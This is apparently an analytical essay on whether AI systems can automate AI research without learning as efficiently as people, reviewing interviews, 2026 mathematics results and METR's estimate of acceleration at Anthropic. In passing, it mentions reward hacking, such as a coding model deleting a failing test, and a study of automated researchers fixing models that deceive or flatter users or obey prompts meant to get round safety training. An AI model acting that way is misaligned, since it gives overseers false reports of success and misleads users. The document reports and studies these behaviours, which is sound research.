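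Small experiments can't always replace large ones, because some methods show no benefit until the model is large enough. One researcher gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve the much smaller GPT-1 or GPT-2. An AI that practised only on small models could wrongly become very confident that the method doesn't work.

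### What 900 times as much labour might achieve

That example comes from Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), which reports interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. In March 2024, the interviewers asked them to imagine each employee replaced by 30 AI copies with the same abilities that think 30 times as fast. The company would then have 900 times as much labour. Its computing power for research would keep growing at the usual rate, and the copies would run on additional hardware.

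Most of the researchers thought the time needed to run experiments would become the main limit. The table converts their estimates into multiples of normal speed. The last column covers only the experimental part of a project.

| Researcher | One of their past projects | AI progress overall | Gain from using smaller experiments where possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 1.5 to 3 times | 5% |
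| 2 | 2 to 10 times | About 3 times | More than from eliminating all bugs, which they put at 1.5 to 2 times |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times, possibly much more | 20 times | 10 times |
| 4 | 10 times | 2.5 to 10 times | "Massively speeds things up" |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 to 10 times | 15–20% |

The imaginary copies have the same cognitive abilities as the employees they replace, presumably including how efficiently they learn. The estimates therefore show what more copies and greater speed might add to human-level learning. AIs that needed far more examples would have to use some of the limited computing power for practice, so they would probably achieve less unless their other strengths made up for it.

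The researchers disagreed most about how much knowledge AIs could gain from limited computing power. One thought that good researchers already choose experiments well, that noise limits how much better anyone could do, and that past experiments are a poor guide to future ones. Another thought that a few experiments probably provide most of the value, so choosing better could help a lot. If the first researcher is right, learning efficiently from past experiments is worth less than Greenblatt's claim suggests, because there is little to learn from them.

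Under Forethought's later formula, 900 times as much labour would make software progress √900, or 30, times as fast. If software accounts for about half of AI progress, as Forethought's earlier figures imply, overall progress would be about 15 times as fast. Only one researcher gave a higher estimate, which is some evidence that the formula overstates the effect of extra labour. The evidence is weak because the interviews covered only five people, all from the interviewers' own professional networks, and took place before most of the progress in AI agents.

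Forethought itself is more optimistic than most of them. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a rough research note it published in April 2025, concludes that there is a good chance a shortage of computing power won't prevent such an explosion. But in its 2026 article, Forethought takes one version of the problem seriously. Some software improvements help only when companies also train larger models on more data. If software would improve half as fast without this scaling, Forethought thinks this could very plausibly keep progress from accelerating on fixed hardware.

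### Getting more from each example

When examples are scarce, a company can use more computing power to learn more from each one. One way is self-distillation, in which a model with a session in its context trains a student, which is the same model without that session. The session has to happen only once. The student can attempt many related tasks, and the company can then give the result to every copy.

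In the example with four events a year, self-distillation would help greatly if the model understood each event in context as well as a person does. It might then need only the person's ten examples, and the extra computation would make the lesson permanent. Patel also likes that the method changes the model only where the lesson affects its actions, which leaves its other skills mostly intact. He estimates that 30–50% of an AI company's computing power goes to running models for users, and that companies currently learn little from this use. Self-distillation could let them learn from much of it. It would help less with the hunches Lee describes if forming them requires a model to absorb patterns from far more experiments than fit in one context.

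A more speculative method, which Patel calls dreaming, is for the AI to build a simulation of its work and practise in it. The main precedent is EfficientZero, a game-playing program from 2021. It learns from real play to predict where each move will lead, then uses those predictions to practise. Patel says EfficientZero would probably beat a person if each had two hours with an unfamiliar Atari game. But the program plays dozens of simulated steps for every step in the real game.

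EfficientZero needs little real play but a great deal of play in total, so whether it learns more efficiently than a person depends on which we count. Forethought counts only real-world data, because an AI has to wait for it. By this measure, any company that turns computing power into useful practice makes its AI more sample-efficient, even if the underlying training method remains just as wasteful.

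A simulation can teach only what its builder already knows or can work out. An AI company knows what a broken network connection looks like in its logs, so it can let an AI practise on thousands of fake breakdowns, but it doesn't know which of two new model designs will work better at full scale. If a simulator could reliably predict this, the full-scale run would be unnecessary. Simulated practice should therefore help an AI more with learning research skills than with discovering new facts.

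Dreaming would also take computing power away from experiments. According to Transformer, some people guess that AI companies already use around 20% of their computing power to generate data.

### Could present methods get there first?

A company may have no reason to pay for efficient learning before it has built an AI researcher. Methods that learn from less data can require so much extra computation on each example that they use more in total. A method that needs a thousandth as many examples but 10,000 times as much computation on each uses ten times as much computation overall. In that case, a company with enough data would reach the same level of research ability sooner with its present method.

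The Chinchilla formula gives a milder example. A model 15 times larger than the best size for a given computing budget can reach the same loss with about a quarter of the data, but training it takes more than three times as much computing power. If text is plentiful, the company would get a better model by using the extra computing power on the usual mix of size and data.

Efficient methods may not all need this much computation. Learning from fewer examples often takes less computation because there is less to process, and nobody knows how much an undiscovered method would need. The argument also applies only where more data is available. For skills that depend on a few full-scale training runs a year, a method that uses less computation but needs more examples may never get enough of them, and a company might pay for far more computation to learn more from each one.

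Patel says AI companies plan to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. Even AIs that need many examples to learn could do part of this work, because they can repeat some of the experiments many times. They could train thousands of small models on the same limited set of text, changing one part of the training method each time, and measure how well each model predicts text it hasn't seen. But they could test only a few times a year whether a method found this way still works in a full-size model. Forethought expects some route to efficient learning to work, although it says it is unclear how much more efficiently language models learn from their training data now than they used to.

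## Can research ability run ahead of general ability?

A company that wants to automate AI research first and fix sample efficiency afterwards needs an AI that excels at research while still poor at much else. Some forecasters expect such systems because AI researchers work entirely on computers and can often measure whether an idea helped.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early version of this argument in 2024. In "II. From AGI to Superintelligence", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that companies need to automate only AI research, not everything, so they can do without robots and biology laboratories. He considered the job fairly straightforward. Researchers read the literature, think of a question, run an experiment, interpret the result and repeat. He also thought some of the biggest advances of the previous decade were very simple, such as adding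 a layer's input to its output, which replaces f(x) with f(x) + x. He said the Chinchilla formula came from fixing a bug in earlier work.

A one-line change can still be hard to find, because most of the countless other one-line changes researchers could try do nothing. Aschenbrenner also imagined AIs with broad abilities. He pictured millions of copies of Alec Radford, a celebrated OpenAI researcher, but with deeper intuitions about machine learning than any person has. The abilities he left out are mostly physical, and Greenblatt leaves those out too. So this argument gives a company a reason to skip robotics, but no reason to skip efficient learning.

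Aschenbrenner suggested a way for AIs to acquire good judgement. An intern at a leading AI company had told him about proposing many experiments and hearing from a senior researcher that the results were already predictable. The senior researcher had learned to predict them from years of trying things. Aschenbrenner thought a company could easily train AIs to predict the outcomes of millions of experiments. If that works, even an AI that learns slowly could pick up much of the senior researcher's skill, at least for small experiments, since nobody has run millions of large ones. He accepted that the last 10% of a researcher's job might be particularly hard to automate, but guessed that this would delay automation by only a couple of years.

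### How Patel changed his mind

Dwarkesh Patel, once a prominent doubter, has made the fullest recent case for lopsided AI researchers. In June 2025, he published a post explaining why he didn't think general AI was imminent, and called continual learning a huge bottleneck. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, he challenged Amodei in February 2026 on whether models that depend on checkable tasks are really general. Amodei answered that he saw plenty of generalisation, and that even without enough of it, AIs would still master everything checkable. Patel told Triggerpod in 2026 that people in Silicon Valley saw him as a sceptic because he thought it would take five to ten years to get AI that can do anything humans can.

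In June 2026 he still attributed most AI progress to more and better data. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The sample efficiency black hole*, he doubted that training had become much more sample-efficient in recent years. He also said that reinforcement learning can only reward a model for a correct solution if the model sometimes finds one, so companies first have to buy examples from human experts in every field they want the model to master.

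By 13 November, Patel had come to expect that AIs would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. He expected them to match the best experts in every field by 2030. He had spent three months debating the question and watching AI improve at work that can be checked, especially mathematics. He also cited evidence that AI was already speeding up research at the leading companies.

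Patel had changed his estimate of how much AI research depends on the abilities that models lack, but he hadn't concluded that models now learn as people do. On 24 November, he said that current AIs are still worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't be his video editor. His new position contradicts the strong version of Greenblatt's claim, though an AI that made up for slow learning by running fast and in many copies would still fit the weak version.

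### Why a good score might be enough

Patel's argument starts from the fact that a computer can calculate some measures of progress in AI research. The most important is the loss on held-out text, which is text the developer kept out of the training data. The loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a change to the training method lowers the loss with the same amount of compute, it has made the model better at prediction, and researchers can establish this without an expert's opinion.

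Such a measure lets AIs improve through practice. Sholto Douglas told Patel (2025) that reinforcement learning could already bring language models to expert performance "given the right feedback loop", although researchers had conclusively shown this only in mathematics and competitive programming.

Patel's second step is that AI companies mainly want a training method that works, whereas mathematicians prove things partly to understand them. To mathematicians, an important new concept such as group theory is worth more than the answers to a hundred small questions. Patel adds that deep learning has needed little new theory in the past decade and a half. An AI that tried thousands of unglamorous ideas and kept those that lowered the loss would be very valuable to its owner, even if it couldn't explain why any of them worked.

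The third step is Patel's point that persistence and wide reading can turn up many such ideas, and might have turned up the transformer two years earlier.

The case is stronger than Patel's summary suggests, because testing the transformer took little compute. Aschenbrenner points out that its inventors trained the original on eight graphics chips for a few days. A company with 800 chips could have tried hundreds of rival designs in a month, scoring each by the quality of its translations.

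But a few hundred designs would be a tiny fraction of the possibilities. If a design involves 20 choices with three options each, there are about 3.5 billion possible designs. The company would need some way of guessing which few hundred to test, and that is the skill in dispute. Douglas also reconstructs the path to the transformer already knowing the result. A fairer experiment would be to train a model only on text from before 2015, let it propose and test designs, and see whether it arrived at the transformer. Until somebody tries this, the example makes it plausible that persistence and wide reading can replace insight, but doesn't demonstrate it.

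### What AI achieved in mathematics in 2026

Patel's strongest evidence comes from mathematics, where models went from adding four-digit numbers unreliably in 2023 to winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. In spring 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* doubted that this reflected a jump in ability, because a mathematician had already got a publicly available model to reproduce the result. OpenAI might simply have searched through many open problems until its model solved one.

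That explanation is harder to apply to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wondered whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, gives a proof that it can. Quanta Magazine accepted the claim in the headline of its article, *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), but noted the controversy around it.

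The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI had set the model to work on all six unsolved Millennium Prize problems and didn't expect it to solve any. Up to 10,000 copies worked for about 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages. The Navier–Stokes work alone took about 130 billion tokens of output, roughly 650 times the number of words Patel thinks a person takes in by age 18. The proof concerns a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force, which the official problem statement allows.

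It isn't clear how much unpublished human work helped the model. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, partly using OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw their work before the pair released it, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

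OpenAI published a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every logical step. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that in October a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean version doesn't match the written paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution and that the mismatch is unlikely to be fatal. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. So the theorem is probably true, but the published explanation doesn't describe the proof the computer checked.

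Official recognition will take longer. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, as Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) explains. OpenAI has said it won't claim the money.

On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster posted their own paper, in which the fluid breaks down with no outside force. Two days later, Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that nobody outside the team had checked it.

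Alpöge's other announcement that day, that he and Anthropic's Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, has stronger support. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its main mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof within a day. The original proof was 17 million lines of code, and *AI #196* reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000.

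These results come close to showing that AIs without human-like learning can do some of the hardest intellectual work, provided that the problem is precise and a computer can check the answer. Experts had also misjudged which problems would require something new. In October, the mathematician Terence Tao thought a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was unlikely before 2050 and would need new kinds of both AI and mathematics, according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*. Such misjudgments are a reason to doubt confident claims that some part of AI research is beyond present methods.

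### Answering questions and asking them

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, points out that proving theorems is only part of mathematics. In an essay Patel quotes, Ord accepts that AIs are starting to automate proof but sees very little evidence that they can ask powerful questions or establish deep new fields. Patel replies that an AI without those abilities still solved a Millennium Prize problem.

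Both are right, and the 2026 results fit Ord's distinction well. Riemann posed his question in 1859, and the Clay institute specified exactly what would count as an answer. Alpöge also chose the approach. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* describes how he steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood, before Claude supplied key steps.

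Another OpenAI result shows how much earlier ideas can matter. In October, the company announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically sound. A committee of five outside physicists accepted it on 10 November. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicist Edward Witten says the proof builds on a very complicated programme Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and that ten people like Balaban might have finished it by the 1990s. Witten guesses that the second half of the problem is still far off because nobody has done similar groundwork for it. That fits Patel's picture of AIs as tireless workers with known ideas, although Witten's guess could be as wrong as Tao's.

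Part of Ord's limit doesn't apply to AI research. Tao said that mathematicians had learned almost nothing from the Riemann proof, and compared the method to strip-mining. But if a strange new design trains a model at half the cost, an AI company can use it immediately and leave the explanation for later.

It also takes less time to find out whether a new concept is useful in AI than in mathematics. Patel's July 2026 interview *Grant Sanderson*, with the maker of the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, has a section on how it can take a century to find out whether a conceptual breakthrough in mathematics was a good one. AI researchers discovered within a few years that the transformer was useful far beyond translation. A developer could reward an AI for concepts that prove useful within a few years, although the AI would get few examples to learn from.

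Another part of the limit does carry over, because somebody must decide what AI researchers should try to improve. Researchers can ask every week how to lower the loss at the same cost, and an AI can work on that question without posing a new one. But reasoning models exist because people asked whether a model would do better if it were trained to think at length before answering. An AI that only worked on questions people gave it might never have asked that.

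Mathematics also has more reliable tests than AI research. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* argues that AI will take over fields that rely on deduction before those that rely on experiment, since only an experiment can decide between two possible theories. AI research relies on experiment. Its experiments run on computers, so they are faster than a chemist's, but a good result on a small model is weaker evidence than a Lean proof.

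Suppose an AI company's models propose 10,000 changes to a training method, and ten of them would help a full-size model. A test on small models passes nine of those ten, but it also passes 1% of the useless changes, which is about 100. Only about one in twelve of the 109 changes that pass would help, and finding out which ones would take more large experiments than the company can run. If the test passed only 0.01% of the useless changes, about ten changes would be left, nearly all of them good. A proof checker is at least that reliable, so mathematicians can let 10,000 agents generate mostly worthless arguments and keep the one that passes. An AI company that did the same with a weaker test would depend on someone's judgement to sort the results.

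### Who defines the measure?

Cindy Wu's objection that most of the work lies in finding measures that models can't game applies again when choosing the test. One difficulty is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one once people aim at it. Another is reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing what its developers intended, as a coding model might by deleting a failing test. Wu adds that such mistakes are expensive to fix later.

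Patel replied with several measures that don't depend on any particular kind of AI. Researchers could time how fast a system masters an unfamiliar video game, or count how many open mathematical problems it solves. They could also train it only on text from before 1700 and see how quickly it works out general relativity. He added that useful inventions tend to improve many scores at once because intelligence is general. For example, developers first debugged reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems, and now use them in many other fields.

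His best argument is the last one, because gaming a single score is much easier than gaming twenty unrelated ones. But some of his measures are weaker than they look. As with ARC-AGI-3, heavy training on similar games could raise a model's score without making it better at learning a job. The general relativity test would be hard to cheat on, but every current system would presumably score zero, so a researcher couldn't use it to judge which of two changes was better.

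Even loss on held-out text has a poor record as a guide to overall progress. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies compare their models by perplexity, another way of expressing the loss. A model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that the figures OpenAI published for its own models barely differ between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress over that period came from reasoning and other training after pretraining, which perplexity does not measure. Perplexity has improved a lot again since GPT-5.3.

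Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI admits that it had little held-out text. Perplexity also depends on how a model divides text into tokens. If one model's tokens are twice as long as another's, a perplexity of 64 per token is as good as the other model's 8, because each guess covers twice as much text. Still, if these figures are roughly right, an AI told in 2023 only to lower the loss would have missed most of the progress of the next three years.

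Mathematicians face a smaller version of Wu's problem. Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file, but a person has to check that the statement matches the problem they meant to solve. For the Riemann hypothesis, specialists did this in a day because mathematicians agree on what Riemann meant. AI researchers have no agreed statement of what "more capable in general" means.

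Patel's reply therefore shows that good measures exist and that AIs can do plenty of useful work with them. But Wu is still right that someone has to notice when a measure has stopped being informative and replace it. People do that now. If an AI couldn't do it, human researchers would remain very useful, and the AI wouldn't meet Greenblatt's definition of a superhuman AI researcher.

In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI developer Zyphra, imagined AIs that are extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark but still disappointing in the real world. He thought this was unlikely because training on narrow tasks already produces some general improvement.

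### When people do the remembering

Someone can doubt that language models will ever reach general intelligence and still expect them to speed up AI research a great deal. Models don't carry lasting memories from one task to the next, but a researcher who remembers why last month's experiment failed can set the direction and have the model write the code and run the next fifty variations. The research also doesn't have to improve language models. Someone who believes in a different kind of AI, such as one that combines neural networks with explicit logical rules, can use today's models to write and test it sooner.

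*beliefs and position mid 2026* (2026), a LessWrong post, takes a similar view. It gives transformers about a 50% chance of finding a better architecture by 2030, even though its author doesn't expect transformers to become transformative AI themselves. The author also thinks an AI could beat the smartest person at the relevant research tasks and still be unable to improve itself as far as its hardware would allow.

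This is a good argument that poor memory needn't stop progress. It is much weaker support for the idea that an AI with poor memory could be a superhuman AI researcher, because people are still supplying the missing ability. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, told Patel in September that researchers are still held up where a model has worse judgement or can't check its own work well enough. A model that writes far more code than a person therefore doesn't make that person 100 times as productive. If people have to read, remember and decide, their speed limits the rate of progress.

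The AIs might replace those people by keeping a shared archive of results and searching it before each experiment. Searching would turn up facts such as which settings failed. It would help less with noticing that six failures from different projects have the same cause, unless the AIs could hold the relevant records in context together and see the connection.

### What would make AI research narrow enough?

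A lopsided AI is most likely to outperform the best researchers if small experiments predict large ones well. In the example with 10,000 proposed changes, the outcome depends on how many useless changes pass the small test. That number depends partly on how neural networks behave, which no one can change, but better methods of extrapolation could lower it, and AIs could help develop them. With a reliable test, a company could tolerate AIs that make wild guesses and learn slowly.

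Research ability could also run ahead of general ability more easily if most of the remaining progress came from doing known things more efficiently. The measures that companies already use would then stay useful for years, and the AIs would rarely have to decide what to measure next. If progress instead depends on changes like the move to reasoning models, the AIs will need broader judgement to see when an old target is no longer worth pursuing. *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that many forecasters now regard research taste as the main thing AIs still lack.

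A field isn't narrow just because all its work can be done on a computer. Novelists and tax advisers can work that way too. More proofs of famous conjectures wouldn't settle whether research ability can run ahead of general ability, because people would already have chosen each question and would already trust the checker.

A more informative test would give an AI the research record up to the end of 2023, a budget for experiments, and an instruction to make the company's models more useful, without saying how to measure usefulness. If the AI spent the whole budget lowering the loss, it would fail in a way that none of the mathematical results could reveal.

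## What have AI systems done in AI research without learning as people do?

AI companies already use their models to help build the next ones, even though training those models takes far more data than a person ever sees. The most detailed outside study of how much this helps comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, whose staff worked with internal data at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is now improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

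### What METR measured

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team amounted to about two and a half full-time people and held about 15 interviews with employees over eleven weeks. Anthropic didn't pay METR but supplied free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what the team could examine, which includes test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and staff numbers, counts of code, staff surveys and internal documents about research that AIs had done on their own.

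METR compared models released years apart using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR's estimate is also uncertain because it depends on the method. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Bot Mutiny describes two explanations METR offers for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent acceleration, or other companies may have tuned their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make Anthropic's own models the better guide. METR also warns that progress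 from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If so, a return to a normal pace would look like an acceleration.

The estimate also depends on models that outsiders can't test. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at the released models could argue that Anthropic's capabilities jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise rose at the old rate. METR could also include internal models, three of which finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* These additions explain why METR's figure is higher than Anthropic's recent ones. Anthropic estimated the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in its September documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, and at 1.7 times in its documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5.

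Readers have to trust METR's judgement more than they would like, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and, METR says, removed most of the evidence that the team had found most informative. Even with that evidence, researchers at both organisations were quite unsure how to interpret it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. He promised Anthropic's own analysis in the coming weeks.

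*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic later told investors, in a filing on 10 November, that it had met a threshold in its safety policy concerning AI-assisted research doubling the pace of AI progress. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, and said it was not relying on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, the company had said in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model didn't meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The filing is mainly a forecast, so it adds little to METR's measurements.

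In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low. But METR has doubts about how Anthropic judges whether models have crossed its thresholds, and thinks these models may already have crossed the early-warning threshold.

The phrase "well-specified tasks" is the part of METR's conclusion that matters most for Greenblatt's claim. A company can raise its models' scores on such tasks by giving them more practice, even if they learn no more from each attempt. A doubling on this index therefore doesn't show that models have begun to learn more efficiently.

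METR also looked for shortages and found no evidence that limits on algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments would significantly slow Anthropic's progress in the next 12 months. This counts somewhat against the idea that a scarcity of experiments and examples already makes efficient learning necessary. But METR's view of these limits changed several times as it received more detail, and it isn't confident in its conclusion. A year is also too short to show what would happen after several major changes of method.

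### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If Anthropic is progressing at 1.9 times its old rate and AI supplies 80% of the increase, it would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation. It is much less certain about the 80% figure, and thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

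Better training methods are an obvious alternative explanation for the speed-up that began in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to past results on four measures of AI capability and tested how well each curve predicted results it hadn't been fitted to. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models. The first reasoning models came out in 2024, within METR's baseline period, so their arrival alone can't explain the speed-up. Later improvements to the same methods might explain part of it.

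Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day into the company's shared software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a July note, METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) argued that, under every standard economic model he tried, coding agents alone must have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and noted that some of his colleagues disagreed with him.

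A simple model shows how much the estimated gain depends on that assumption. Suppose research output is proportional to the square root of the amount of code times the square root of all other work. If other work stays the same, eight times as much code multiplies research output by √8, or about 2.8. But if much of the new code is padding, or serves experiments that nobody would have bothered with before, the eightfold increase might be worth only as much as a doubling. Research output would then grow by a factor of √2, or about 1.4.

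Employees' estimates are much higher. In informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, Infobae reports, because respondents put little effort into their answers and one person's gain isn't the same as the company's. In its May 2026 review of another Anthropic risk report, METR had criticised a staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. It had also found in previous research that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get.

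The employees' estimates could be right even if the company as a whole speeds up much less. By Amdahl's law, if AI makes half of a researcher's work 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, her whole job goes only about 1.8 times as fast. She could still honestly answer "12" if she is thinking mainly of the work she hands to Claude.

The doubling still surprised many people who follow AI closely. Mowshowitz writes that METR's own team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If METR is right, Greenblatt underestimated how much AIs with their present weaknesses could help, so his judgement of which abilities research needs deserves some caution. The doubling doesn't contradict his claim about superhuman AI researchers, because these AIs still work with people.

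### Helping researchers is not replacing them

Anthropic employees told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, although METR saw some signs that AIs would soon contribute more on their own. According to McCandlish's summary, METR thinks AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes Anthropic's scale for how much of its research its models do, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while people oversee it. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but it wasn't fully autonomous in any area.

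By Amdahl's law, if the 26% is a share of working time and Claude did all of it instantly, research would go 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed of research, people and AIs would also have to do the remaining 74% about one and a half times as fast. On this rough calculation, a company could get much of its speed-up from tasks that people still lead.

The index has weaknesses as a measure of automation. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and Business Today notes that the company recognises the risk in having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work. Cheap AI labour also changes what work gets done. Suppose researchers still run 100 experiments a month, as they did before, and Claude leads another 35 that previously weren't worth anyone's time. Claude's share is then 26%, although it hasn't taken over any experiments that people used to do.

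In *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI added that people still set its research priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours by OpenAI's agents had needed human intervention.

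That share is hard to interpret because we don't know what the people did. They might have supplied a missing password, which takes no research judgement, or told an agent that it was testing the wrong hypothesis, which may be the most important part of the task. Either way, these agents are far from Greenblatt's standard for a superhuman AI researcher, under which adding people would barely help. OpenAI's next target is an AI researcher by March 2028.

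A doubling in speed is a poor sign of how close AIs are to replacing people. Forethought roughly calculated that overall speed would about double at AI-human parity, when a company's AIs alone could match its researchers. By METR's estimate, Anthropic may have reached that speed-up while its researchers still direct most of the work.

### Results on tasks with a score

AIs have done best on their own where a computer can measure every attempt. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to make a piece of training code run faster. Anthropic reports that its models' speed-up has grown from about 3 times to about 52 times. A model can change the code, time it, and keep the change if it helped. It can keep trying even if it learns little from each failure.

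*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 paper from the Anthropic Fellows Program, reports a more demanding test. Alignment research tries to make AIs behave as their developers intend, and the paper's automated alignment researchers had to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in a model, such as deceiving users, flattering them, or obeying prompts designed to get round its safety training. They proposed training methods and data to improve the model's scores on several safety benchmarks at once without much reducing its general capabilities.

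Twenty-eight experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to devise a method for the same benchmarks, and their methods did worse than the agents' best ones. The agents' best methods also worked on a benchmark that hadn't guided the research, in longer test conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large as the one the agents had worked with. A method that only exploited quirks of the original benchmarks would probably have failed these checks.

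The comparison was uneven. The people developed "one-shot" methods, which suggests that they couldn't keep revising their ideas as results came in, while repeated trials are an agent's main strength. A fair test of judgement would give both sides the same number of training runs. But if agents can run many cheap trials and end up with a better method, a company will want to use them however little they learn from each trial. The study is good evidence that practice can make up for slow learning when someone has already built the benchmarks.

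The agents did no better when they started from the human researchers' ideas. The paper suggests that they may therefore not need guidance from experienced researchers. That is plausible for choosing a method, but people had already given the agents a list of failures to fix and tests for each one. The result doesn't show whether the agents could have noticed a kind of failure that wasn't on the list.

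### Results on open research questions

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents without giving them a score to improve. The agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Each paper's authors then graded the agents' work.

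With this design, the agents couldn't have learned the answers from published papers. The graders had also spent far longer on the question than an ordinary peer reviewer would, so they were more likely to notice if a polished report had missed the point.

The agents did all the engineering without human help, but they made no substantial progress on the research questions. The original authors rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome, so the failure doesn't seem specific to Anthropic's model.

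Two projects are a very small sample, and the graders may have preferred their own approach to an unfamiliar one. A good research group might also have failed in six days, since papers like these can take months. The result shows that these agents didn't replace the original authors, but it doesn't show how far they were behind a typical researcher. Newer models may also do better, since the agents used models from before July 2026.

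The agents' engineering is still informative, because Owen's interviewees had found engineering slow. If researchers can delegate all of it, they have more time for the questions the agents couldn't answer. This would help explain how Anthropic could speed up so much with AIs that can't yet do research independently.

### Which parts of research can AIs do?

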